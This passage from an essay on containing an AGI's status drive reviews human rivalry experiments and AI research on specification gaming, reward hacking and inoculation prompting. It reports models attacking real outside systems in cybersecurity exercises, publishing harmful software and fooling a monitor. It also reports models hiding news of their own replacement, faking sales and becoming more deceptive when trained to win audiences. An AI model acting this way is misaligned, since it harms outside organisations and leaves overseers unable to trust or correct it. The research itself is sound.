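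The people who stopped Trump in 2021 are a better test. Pence and the Republican officials in Georgia wanted their party's candidate to win, but they refused to help him, which angered many of the party's voters. They may partly have feared prosecution, but it seems at least as likely that they believed the rules bound them. That belief would also have affected Trump's calculation, because he would have had a much better chance of staying in office if Pence, the judges and the Georgia officials had all been willing to go along with him.

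## Experiments on rivalry for rank and on shared goals

It is hard to tell from elections or science how far people will go for rank alone, because an election winner also gets an office and a successful scientist may get a better job. Experiments can remove these other rewards. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) paid French students a fixed wage for a dull task and let some of them pay to change their rank. Between a third and a half of those students did so at least once, although a higher rank earned them nothing.

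### Paying to come first

The 585 students worked in groups of three for ten rounds of up to two minutes each, and a computer regrouped them before every round. They decoded numbers into letters using a grid on the screen. Charness and colleagues chose this task because it was boring, and they left two magazines in each cubicle for anyone who preferred to read. Every student received one euro per round, even for doing nothing.

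Students who saw only their own scores averaged 23.15 correct answers per round. Those who also saw the scores of the other two people in their group averaged 28.84, about 25% more. Students who could not see the ranking did nothing in 8% of rounds, compared with less than 1% for those who could. In some versions, the screen also gave a "gold medal" to whoever came first and a "donkey hat" to whoever came last. These symbols slightly reduced effort.

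Once the work was finished, some of the remaining students could buy extra points for themselves, and the others could pay to take points away from people in their group. Each point bought or removed cost five cents. The group could see when someone had bought points, but saboteurs stayed anonymous. Sabotage did not affect the victim's pay.

| What students could do | Share who paid in an average round | Share who paid at least once in ten rounds |
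|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, without symbols | 7% | 35% |
| Sabotage, with medal and hat | 14% | 51% |
| Buy points, without symbols | 15% | 35% |
| Buy points, with medal and hat | 15% | 41% |

When there were no symbols, students who sabotaged spent an average of 20% of the round's wage on it, and those who bought points spent 28%. The medal and the hat had no value outside the room, but students who could sabotage did so considerably more when these symbols were on the screen.

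Saboteurs mostly targeted the person ranked immediately above them, or someone with the same score, which suggests they wanted to move up rather than relieve boredom or enjoy hurting strangers. Some of the sabotage was also revenge. Students who had lost points in one round sabotaged more in the next, even though they did not know who had attacked them and were now in a different group.

Students who bought points could hardly have expected the group to admire a score that everyone knew was partly bought. But each new group saw how many times its members had come first and last in earlier rounds, and a bought win counted the same as an earned one. A good record would help a student win admiration if people decide whom to admire partly by copying others, as Henrich and Gil-White think.

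Students who sabotaged others were not breaking any rules, because Charness and colleagues offered sabotage as an option, described it neutrally and attached no penalty to it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do when a contest permits sabotage than of how many would cheat when a contest forbids it. Charness and colleagues suggest that firms announce heavy penalties, but they did not test whether this works.

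An extra version with medals and hats tested whether a less precise ranking reduces sabotage. Students saw the others' scores only to within two points. Half of them still sabotaged someone at least once, almost exactly the same share as with precise scores.

### Three ways to overtake Inès

Suppose Inès has 30 points, Luc has 28 and Marc has 20. To come first, Luc can decode three more letters, buy three points, or pay to take three points from Inès.

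| What Luc does | Inès's score | Luc's score | Marc's score | Luc's rank | Real output of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 28 | 20 | Second | 78 |
| Decodes three more letters | 30 | 31 | 20 | First | 81 |
| Buys three points | 30 | 31 | 20 | First | 78 |
| Takes three points from Inès | 27 | 28 | 20 | First | 75 |

If Luc cares only about his rank, all three options are equally good, and he will choose the easiest. Sabotage would cost him 15 cents, while three more letters might be beyond his ability. An AGI rewarded for rank would face the same choice, and some existing AI systems have cheated at games they were told to win.

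In the real experiment, sabotage reduced output mainly by discouraging students from working. Students in groups where sabotage was possible averaged 25.09 points, 13% below the 28.84 of students who could see the ranking but not change it. Sabotage destroyed less than half a point per student. The other 3.3 points of the gap came from students decoding fewer letters.

Charness and colleagues think the hostile setting demoralised people. Students who never sabotaged anyone did markedly less work, even in rounds when nobody attacked them. But students who never bought points also did less work than those who bought them, so some of the honest students may have cared less about the task. In both versions, the people who worked hardest were also more inclined to pay for a better rank, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to select competitors for their drive.

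Buying points did much less damage. Students who had that option still averaged 28.14 correct answers, nearly as many as those who could only see the ranking. A false score can mislead judges, but it doesn't damage anyone else's work.

### Rivalry between classmates

Students were less likely to sabotage when everyone in the group came from the same school, but bought more points for themselves. Charness and colleagues suggest that people are especially competitive with their peers, as long as the rivalry does not harm those peers. Students in same-sex groups also bought more points, but they did not sabotage less.

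This is mildly encouraging for the proposal. An AGI that regarded its rivals as colleagues might be less willing to ruin their work. But it might also be more willing to exaggerate its own, which could harm the people relying on that work.

### Robbers Cave

The classmates attended the same school but had no shared goal. In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma to test whether a common task could reconcile groups that a contest had turned against each other. The campers were boys of about 11 and 12 who did not know they were in an experiment.

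In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961), Sherif, Harvey and colleagues describe choosing boys who got on well at school and at home, came from similar families and had never met. This made it unlikely that any hostility would come from old quarrels or a few troubled children. The boys lived in two separate groups, which became the Eagles and the Rattlers. Once each group had its own leaders and customs, the staff brought them together for a tournament with prizes that only one side could win.

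The boys began to insult each other, fight and raid each other's cabins. They overestimated their own side's performance and underestimated the other side's, so they would have made poor judges of the contest. Each group also became more united, and one replaced its leader because he did too little in the competition. The staff then brought the groups together for meals, a film and fireworks, but the boys used these occasions to trade more insults.

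The staff next gave the two groups problems that neither could solve alone. The groups had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film they wanted, and fix the only vehicle that could fetch their food when everyone was hungry. They cooperated on the first task but became hostile again once it was over. The friction faded only after several joint tasks.

In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif reports that at the height of the conflict, the boys in one group chose almost no friends from the other. After the joint tasks, 23% of their choices were from the other group, and 36% of that group's choices were from theirs. The share of very harsh judgements, such as calling all of the others stinkers, fell from 21% to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other.

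### The camp that failed

Sherif had run a similar camp in 1953. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people who were there described sportsmanship and helpfulness between the groups in interviews, where Sherif had expected animosity. In the magazine's account, the experimenters tried to raise tension by keeping the teams' scores close. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism, and a rumour spread that the camp was an experiment in which the boys were supposed to fight.

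Gina Perry uncovered much of this by tracking down former campers and studying Sherif's records for her book *The Lost Boys*. According to the New Statesman, one man she found remembered that the tournament prize in 1953 was a set of knives, and that he woke up in hospital after a baseball knocked him out. The Australian Book Review reports that Sherif aborted the 1953 study and suppressed it, and that his team engineered the group dynamics at Robbers Cave too. In his own summary, Sherif mentions the 1953 camp but bases his conclusions on Robbers Cave and a 1949 camp.

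The boys in the 1953 camp had formed friendships before the staff divided them, but this may not explain the failure, because the 1949 camp also began with everyone together and its groups still came into conflict. With only three camps that differed in many ways, we can't tell which difference mattered. Robbers Cave also had no comparison group that went without the joint tasks, so some of the hostility might have faded without them once the tournament was over.

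Robbers Cave is decent evidence that a contest can turn ordinary boys against each other, but not that contests usually do, because the organisers wanted hostility and worked to produce it. Staff at a normal camp would presumably have stopped the cabin raids on the first night.

*Them and Us* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) points out that Sherif's theory could be right even if he manipulated the study. Researchers have since tested similar ideas more carefully by randomly assigning who plays with whom.

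### Playing with and against other castes

The economist Matt Lowe ran one of these tests in India, and VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* summarises it. Lowe recruited 1,261 young men from different castes and randomly assigned them to month-long cricket leagues or to a control group. Some players joined single-caste teams and others joined mixed-caste teams. Lowe also assigned opponents at random, so the number of opponents from other castes varied between players.

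Players with teammates from other castes formed more friendships and traded more efficiently across caste lines. Playing against other castes had the opposite effect on both, even though these were amateur leagues with no national pride at stake. This is better evidence than Robbers Cave on whether a contest can contain rivalry, because Lowe did not need the players to quarrel.

Across the leagues as a whole, the benefits of having teammates from other castes outweighed the harm of having opponents from other castes. Lowe told the American Economic Association that schools could similarly use small group projects to give pupils shared goals, so that they "succeed and fail together".

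A designer could apply this by choosing an AGI's teammates and opponents. If Lowe's findings about castes carry over to AGIs, a team of AGIs playing a team of humans would be the worst arrangement, and mixed teams would be better. But Lowe studied young men who already lived alongside other castes, and nobody knows whether teammates would affect an AGI's attitudes in the same way.

### Christian and Muslim footballers in Iraq

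The political scientist Salma Mousa tested mixed teams where relations were much worse. In 2014 the Islamic State group (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, and about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* describes two-month football leagues for Christians who had lost their homes.

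Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur teams and told each one that it would receive three extra players, who might or might not be Christian. She then randomly assigned each team either three Muslims or three more Christians. The Muslim and Christian newcomers were equally skilled on average and played about the same number of minutes. All the Muslims had also fled from ISIS and made up only about a quarter of each mixed team, which probably made the Christians more comfortable with them.

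Christians on mixed teams became friendlier towards the Muslims they met through football. They were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team again, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims. Some of them were still training with their old teammates, but 15% of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

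Mousa also looked at what the players did away from football. Each player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes' drive away. They could also bring their families to a mixed dinner and dance, and give a dollar to either a Christian organisation or one that helped people of both religions. Mousa found no clear difference in any of these choices between Christians with Muslim teammates and those without. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to call ethnic and religious divisions arbitrary, but they were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslims just as much for what Christians had suffered.

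The change may have stopped there for several reasons. A trip to Mosul takes more time, fuel and courage than voting for a footballer, so a modest improvement in attitudes might not have been enough to bring players to the restaurant there. The Christians on unmixed teams also met Muslims as opponents, which may have narrowed the gap between them and the Christians on mixed teams. When Mousa compared the mixed teams with a separate league that had no Muslims, the mixed teams did behave better towards strangers. But players weren't randomly assigned to that league, so they may have differed from the start.

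Players on mixed teams that reached the final also became more tolerant of Muslim strangers, much as victories by African national teams brought citizens together. Winning may have made the experience good enough to change how players saw Muslims in general, or teams whose members got on well may have won more matches. If players become more tolerant of strangers only when they win, mixed teams have the same drawback as national ones.

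Competition did not seem to worsen relations between the groups in Iraq. Matches between mixed and all-Christian teams produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches, and players on the all-Christian teams did not become more prejudiced during the season. This is somewhat at odds with Lowe's result, but Lowe counted friendships and trades, which could fall without anyone becoming more prejudiced. He also assigned opponents at random, which makes his finding stronger evidence.

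VoxDev reports on a more recent Indian experiment in which Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis compared brief contact with many members of another group and long contact with one. Meeting many people corrected mistaken beliefs about the group, while getting to know one person built social and economic ties. The effects were again limited, as neither kind of contact fully changed how people treated the rest of the group.

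An AGI that learned in the same way might come to value its human colleagues but not people it had never worked with. Its colleagues would then have trouble noticing the problem, because it would treat them well.

### Sharing the credit

Shared goals made sabotage pointless in the joint tasks at Robbers Cave, because a boy who wrecked the food vehicle would have gone hungry with everyone else. But shared goals did not remove rank. Sherif and colleagues saw boys move up and down within their own groups during the joint tasks, as they had during the tournament. This could be healthy if a boy rises because he is good at fixing things, but it also gives him a reason to make sure he gets credit for the repairs.

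Suppose Amina, Jonas and Kei run a malaria project together. If all three work on it full time, it earns 120 units of public admiration, and each gets a third, or 40 units. If Amina spends some of her time giving interviews about her own part, the project achieves less and earns only 108. But if the public gives more credit to the person it has heard of most, and her share rises to 45%, she gets 48.6 units and is better off giving the interviews.

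| How the public divides the credit | Amina's credit if she only works | Amina's credit if she also gives interviews |
|---|---|---|
| By who is best known | 40 | 48.6 |
| Equally | 40 | 36 |

Her interviews have the same effect as Luc's sabotage, in that she gains while the group achieves less. She doesn't need to harm Jonas or Kei directly, and they might not realise that she has made them worse off.

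Equal credit removes this temptation but creates a temptation to work less. If an extra month of Amina's work would earn the project 30 more units, she would receive only ten of them, so she may decide to take the month off. The students in Charness's study worked least hard when nobody could compare them. But they had no common goal, and a team that cared about malaria might work hard without a ranking. The structural genomics groups in Hill and Stein's study, which shared a mission, are an encouraging example.

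Mousa's sportsmanship prize is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring how people share credit. Having Muslim teammates made Christians much more willing to choose a Muslim for the prize. But only newcomers on other teams were eligible, so nobody had to give up a prize he might have won himself. In a harder test, a successful team would divide a prize among its own members, and researchers would then check whether they still wanted to work together.

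### Who is left outside

Sherif knew that giving two groups a common enemy was a quicker way to unite them. This worked when he tried it at the 1949 camp, but he did not use it again at Robbers Cave because uniting groups against others leads to larger and more destructive conflicts in the long run.

The sports leagues used a mild form of the same method. Lowe's and Mousa's players cooperated to beat another team, and Lowe found that the contest brought teammates together but made opponents less friendly. His results can't show how much good the cooperation would have done without an opponent. At Robbers Cave, the water shortage and the broken-down vehicle could unite all the boys at the camp because solving these problems didn't require anyone to lose.

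The cooperative version of the proposal would therefore work best with achievements of that kind. But people can turn almost any shared goal into a race by forming two teams to pursue it, as happened with the Navier–Stokes equations.

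## AI agents given contests to win

Researchers have given AI systems many contests to win, and some of the systems have cheated. The systems tried to win because their training rewarded winning or because somebody told them to, and nobody has shown that any of them wants status for its own sake. Their behavior is evidence about whether an agent with a goal stays within the bounds of a contest, but only indirect evidence about an AGI that cared what people thought of it.

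Reward-seeking is the closest existing idea to an AI that wants approval. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and pursues that instead of what its designers intended. OpenAI notes that such a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. These motives could be very hard to tell apart from outside.

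Most of the cheating was specification gaming, which Anthropic describes as satisfying the letter of a model's training but not necessarily the spirit. In a well-known early example, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. The program broke no rule of the game, but its designers had assumed that a high score meant good racing.

### Hide-and-seek

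In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the reverse. The only other scoring rule was a ten-point penalty for any agent that strayed too far outside the play area.

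The agents at first moved more or less at random and improved by playing against copies of themselves. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps out of reach. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers found a quirk in the simulated physics that let them stand on a box and ride it to the shelter.

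It is debatable whether that was cheating, since the seekers had no instructions about how boxes should behave. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that other agents made ramps disappear from the play area or launched themselves into the air. It also reports that when leaving the play area carried no penalty, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Hiders win by staying out of sight, so running away satisfied the rules. OpenAI remarked that agents quite often exploit their environment in ways its builders did not intend.

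The ten-point penalty for leaving the play area was large, since a team could gain only one point at a time by hiding. But the penalty was the agents' only reason to stay inside, and the designers had to foresee that agents might leave before they could penalize it. Leaving also did no harm, because there was nothing outside the play area. The agents could not do much besides play hide-and-seek anyway. Baker and colleagues tried them on five other tasks in the same simulated world, and practice at hide-and-seek helped only slightly, on three of them.

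### A chess game and a sales quota

Later systems had more ways to act outside the game they were playing. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues asked language models to beat a chess program that was far too strong for them. Some reasoning models, which learn from reward to work through a problem in writing before they act, tampered with the game instead of playing it. Older models mostly did this only after a hint that ordinary play would not succeed. At a tournament, tampering would be pointless because an arbiter would restore the position and disqualify the player.

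One artificial chess game is a narrow test, so Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model working in sales could reach its quota on the last day of the quarter only by recording sales that should not count. In another, a customer service model had to send every customer a link for rating its work, but could raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers.

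In the setting most like a rivalry over status, a model acted as an email assistant and decided which messages its user should read. In one message, a colleague recommended replacing the assistant with a better one. Nishimura-Gasparian et al. compared how often models hid this message with how often they hid a similar one about replacing a different assistant. A model that hid only the message about its own replacement was keeping its user from learning about a competitor.

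All of the leading models they tested gamed the measure at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. None of these models is current, so the ranking matters less than why they cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training in reasoning. In each pair, the model with this training cheated more, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings but only 43% in the others. This may be because models learned to cheat on the coding problems in their training and carried the habit over to similar tasks.

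Part of the increase may just reflect greater ability, because some earlier models were not good enough at the harder tasks to cheat at them. This is still a concern for the proposal, since an AGI would be even more capable. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting them give up, made cheating much rarer but did not stop it.

### Exercises that reached real computers

Computer security specialists train with "capture the flag" contests, in which they break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. The contests permit conduct that would be a crime elsewhere, so everyone needs to know their exact limits.

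In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had gone beyond such exercises and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a fourth. In all four, the instructions described a fictional scenario and told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake meant that it did. They also did not list which machines the model was allowed to attack.

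| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

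Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published harmful software in a public repository used by programmers worldwide, and 15 outside machines installed it before the repository removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software. The model then used what it had obtained from one of these companies to get into its live database.

The agent had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. At one point it wrote that a website's defences against automated users smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing the software on the real repository would be an attack, which was not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident that everything was simulated. When the security companies' machines installed the software, it took them for part of the exercise.

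To test whether this mistake was understandable, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time.

In July Anthropic said these cases were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the conduct was misaligned, because the models read evidence selectively to justify carrying on and recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

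Its best evidence for recklessness came from replaying parts of the Mythos 5 session with small changes. Stronger signs of a real target made the model far more likely to write that the target might be real, but hardly affected whether the model went ahead. At one decisive point, the share of replays in which it wrote this rose from about 11% to 88%. If the model had simply been mistaken, stronger evidence should have stopped it. It abandoned its planned route only after an unambiguous statement that the machine was live, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

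Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when a question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13%). Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but Byrnes worries about effects of this kind, in which an agent learns to look honest to whoever is watching. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden what they did, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

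### What made the models stop

Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real, with almost the same name as the fictional target, but acted on the assumption that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. So at least one model kept to a clearly stated boundary, although it had not checked where the boundary was.

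Reminders wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays right after reading a message about the limits of the exercise, but in only 40% three steps later. Explaining the rules once, before the contest, would have had little influence on it.

The models were more likely to stop when they could do so without losing anything. The internal research model had searched for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. In replays, Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and it always used the command within four steps of losing the machine. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up as soon as its task became impossible and seven more times later, but its command for doing so did not work. In Przeworski's account, defeated parties also accept losing more readily when defeat is bearable.

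Anthropic has begun training models on ordinary tasks that it has made impossible, rewarding them only for accepting failure. It had some early tasks of this kind when it trained Mythos 5, but it released a version trained without them, which its employees found more usable. It now calls that choice a mistake. In a later comparison, adding more of this training produced a model that was less inclined to explain away the evidence. This suggests that contests for an AGI should reward losing honestly as well as winning.

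Automated referees had trouble too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the exercise was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, but still not well. Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real case.

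Better equipment would probably have prevented all four incidents, but not every breach that year was caused by faulty equipment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. OpenAI also disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

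### Selling, campaigning and posting

A capture-the-flag contest has a clear result because the competitor either finds the text or doesn't, but in many status contests the winner is whoever people like best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how learning to win this second kind of contest affects a language model's honesty.

El and Zou used two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The models competed in three kinds of contest: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who read two competing versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winners. In one form of the training, the model also learned to predict the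 audience's comments.

They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories, in competition with the untrained versions. A separate model checked each message against the original facts, and human reviewers checked that its judgements were accurate. These are the results for training that included the comments:

| Contest | Model | Win rate above 50%, in points | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
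|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though nobody rewarded the models for lying and their instructions were to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was at least 78. The campaign statements also became more populist, with more talk of enemies attacking the constitution.

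Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different ways of training Llama, so the tradeoff was less neat than the abstract suggests. Deception and success also didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but barely more successful, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

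El and Zou found that real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 56% of 925 choices. Better writing could explain that preference as easily as false claims could. The study also can't separate rivalry from the wish to please, because it did not include a model that learned from an audience without a competitor. But either motive would be a problem for an AGI that wanted admiration. The simulated audience couldn't check the facts, so the model faced no penalty for a false detail that made a message more appealing. El and Zou did not test whether a penalty for false claims would have prevented them.

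### Debating to survive

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes rivalry easier to isolate by comparing the same debates with and without it. Four leading models of the time discussed a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the models were also told that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model scored their answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, which together formed a measure of over-competition.

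| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition made the models ruder and more boastful on every task, and the increase was about six times larger on the tasks with no correct answer. Competition also lowered the factual accuracy score for persuasive essays from 0.50 to 0.26 and the share of correct answers to the factual questions from 24% to 20%. This fits the contrast between mathematics, where a computer can settle who is right, and art, where competitors can gain a lot by influencing the judges.

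The fair judge was another model that commented on the quality of each answer after every round. It made the debaters more polite and, on the open questions, more accurate. But on the hard factual questions, accuracy fell to 10%, perhaps because the judge's comments discouraged the guesses that such questions require. A biased judge, which praised its favourites whatever they wrote, led several models to flatter it. When the debaters judged each other instead, they behaved better at first, but as the eliminations went on they disparaged their opponents more to save themselves.

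The debates were not contained contests in the proposal's sense, because the models' survival was supposedly at stake, so the results may reflect the threat more than rivalry over rank. The models may also have been imitating the many human stories about fights to the death. Byrnes's point that a polite language model may only be copying polite people applies equally to rude models.

Ma and colleagues did look for a kind of spillover. After each debate, they told each model once that it had won and once that it had lost, and each time asked what it thought of the others. As losers, all four praised their opponents more than 90% of the time. As winners, three of them did so at least as often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised its opponents 60% of the time. This is weak evidence that the hostility mostly ended with the debate, since a model gives up nothing by praising an opponent on a questionnaire.

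### Cheating that spread

Spillover could also make an agent that learns to cheat in one contest less trustworthy everywhere. Researchers usually call specification gaming during training "reward hacking", and it is more worrying at that stage because the reward reinforces it.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks like those the company used to train its products. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which summarises the study, the model then sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its trainers' aims, though none of this had anything to do with passing tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that misconduct clearly increased once models began to cheat and did not increase in models that never learned to.

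Anthropic found the same thing in 2026 when it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat. In a simulated exercise modelled on a real attack, that version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so in any run. But learning to cheat does not always lead to such serious misbehavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat from reward alone without becoming egregiously misaligned.

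One explanation is that a model learns what sort of character it is from what it does in training. If so, a model that is rewarded for cheating may come to act like a cheat in general. This would reverse the process in Sam the climber, who reports his solo climbs honestly because he thinks of himself as an honest person.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

If that explanation is right, it should matter whether the model's conduct counts as cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that it was allowed to cheat, a method called inoculation prompting. The model kept cheating, but this led to much less misconduct of other kinds.

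Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a test, and it finds a way to pass without solving the problem. If its instructions forbid this, the reward for passing strengthens a tendency to break rules for gain. If they allow it, the reward instead strengthens a tendency to act within the instructions. When the developers remove the permission after training, a model that has learned to follow its instructions should solve the problem honestly.

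Several experiments support this account:

- In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that had permission to cheat scored about as well on later tests of conduct as models that had never learned to.
- *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that learned from examples consisting entirely of cheating. With two of the four permissive instructions, the models ended up writing more correct programs than before the training. Instructions that had nothing to do with cheating worked much less well.
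- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time when a line in their training instructions pointed to a loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed the line.

People distinguish between how they act in a contest and how they act outside it. A poker player who bluffs all evening does not usually become a liar at work, because everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing. This suggests that an AGI could be ruthless inside a contest and considerate outside it, provided its designers mark the contest clearly.

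The distinction can break down, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad conduct, such as telling obvious lies, with instructions that made it acceptable. The models behaved well on ordinary tests but misbehaved when a question included instructions resembling those from training, even if the new instructions were harmless or meant the opposite. The misconduct was also worse than anything in the training examples. Training the models on their own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, made the misconduct less common but did not eliminate it.

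*Conditional misalignment* dealt mostly with models that learned from examples rather than from reward. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against cheating learned from reward, and notes that Anthropic has used it to train some Claude models. A general belief that cheating is acceptable also does not seem to be enough to stop misconduct from spreading. In *Shallow Beliefs*, a model learned this belief from specially written documents and defended it in debate, but misconduct still spread when the model learned to cheat.

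The permission therefore seems to work because it is present when the model cheats, which is dangerous if the model later sees permission where there is none. Mythos 5 made roughly that mistake in the exercise, which allowed attacks on simulated targets, when it went on treating real targets as simulated. Anthropic notes that its models do much of their training in simulations, so they may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

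An AGI that had learned to bluff in tournaments might similarly treat a business negotiation or an election as another tournament. Designers could reduce the danger by choosing contests that don't require conduct that would be wrong elsewhere. An AGI that mistook the real world for a theorem-proving contest would probably do little harm, but models that mistook it for a hacking contest have already gained access to other people's computers.

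## How a status drive could be tied to chosen achievements

The most direct way to contain an AGI's rivalry would be to make it want status only at chess. A language model could interpret that goal from a written instruction, but programmers could not write it into the reward function of a brain-like AGI, because the reward function has no concept of status or chess. The AGI's learning system would form both concepts later from experience, and the programmers could not know in advance how it would represent them.

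### Why the reward function can't name a contest

Byrnes calls this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025), he imagines feeling stung when an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. His brain learned everything it knows about Rita, politics and insults during his lifetime, so his genes could not have specified which neurons should trigger that feeling.

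Byrnes still thinks the wish for admiration is innate. Small children crave admiration before it brings them anything, and adults want it even when it is useless. For example, Byrnes would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for his career. The wish also seems to exist in every culture but to vary greatly in strength between people, as hunger and sensitivity to pain do.

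Byrnes's solution is that the innate circuits respond to feelings. When we watch a stranger take a punch in the stomach, we flinch a little because the thought of the stranger's stomach overlaps with the thought of our own. The overlap sends a weak, brief copy of the feeling to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where innate circuits can react to it. Other innate circuits detect faces and voices. Together, these circuits can recognise a simple situation in which another person is present, is thinking about us and feels good. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes how Approval Reward makes that situation rewarding.

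This signal doesn't show why the other person feels good. A clever checkmate, a joke and a flattering lie can all produce the same smile and the same reward. An AGI would come to want many things because they had led to smiles, and status at chess would be just one of them.

Imagined approval is rewarding too, so the reward would continue after the chess club closed. Byrnes would not be surprised if some people imagined approval 10,000 times a day. When somebody important to him praises one of his posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he suspects he is enjoying each paragraph again through that person's eyes. An AGI that worked this way could reward itself at any time for anything it thought its audience would like.

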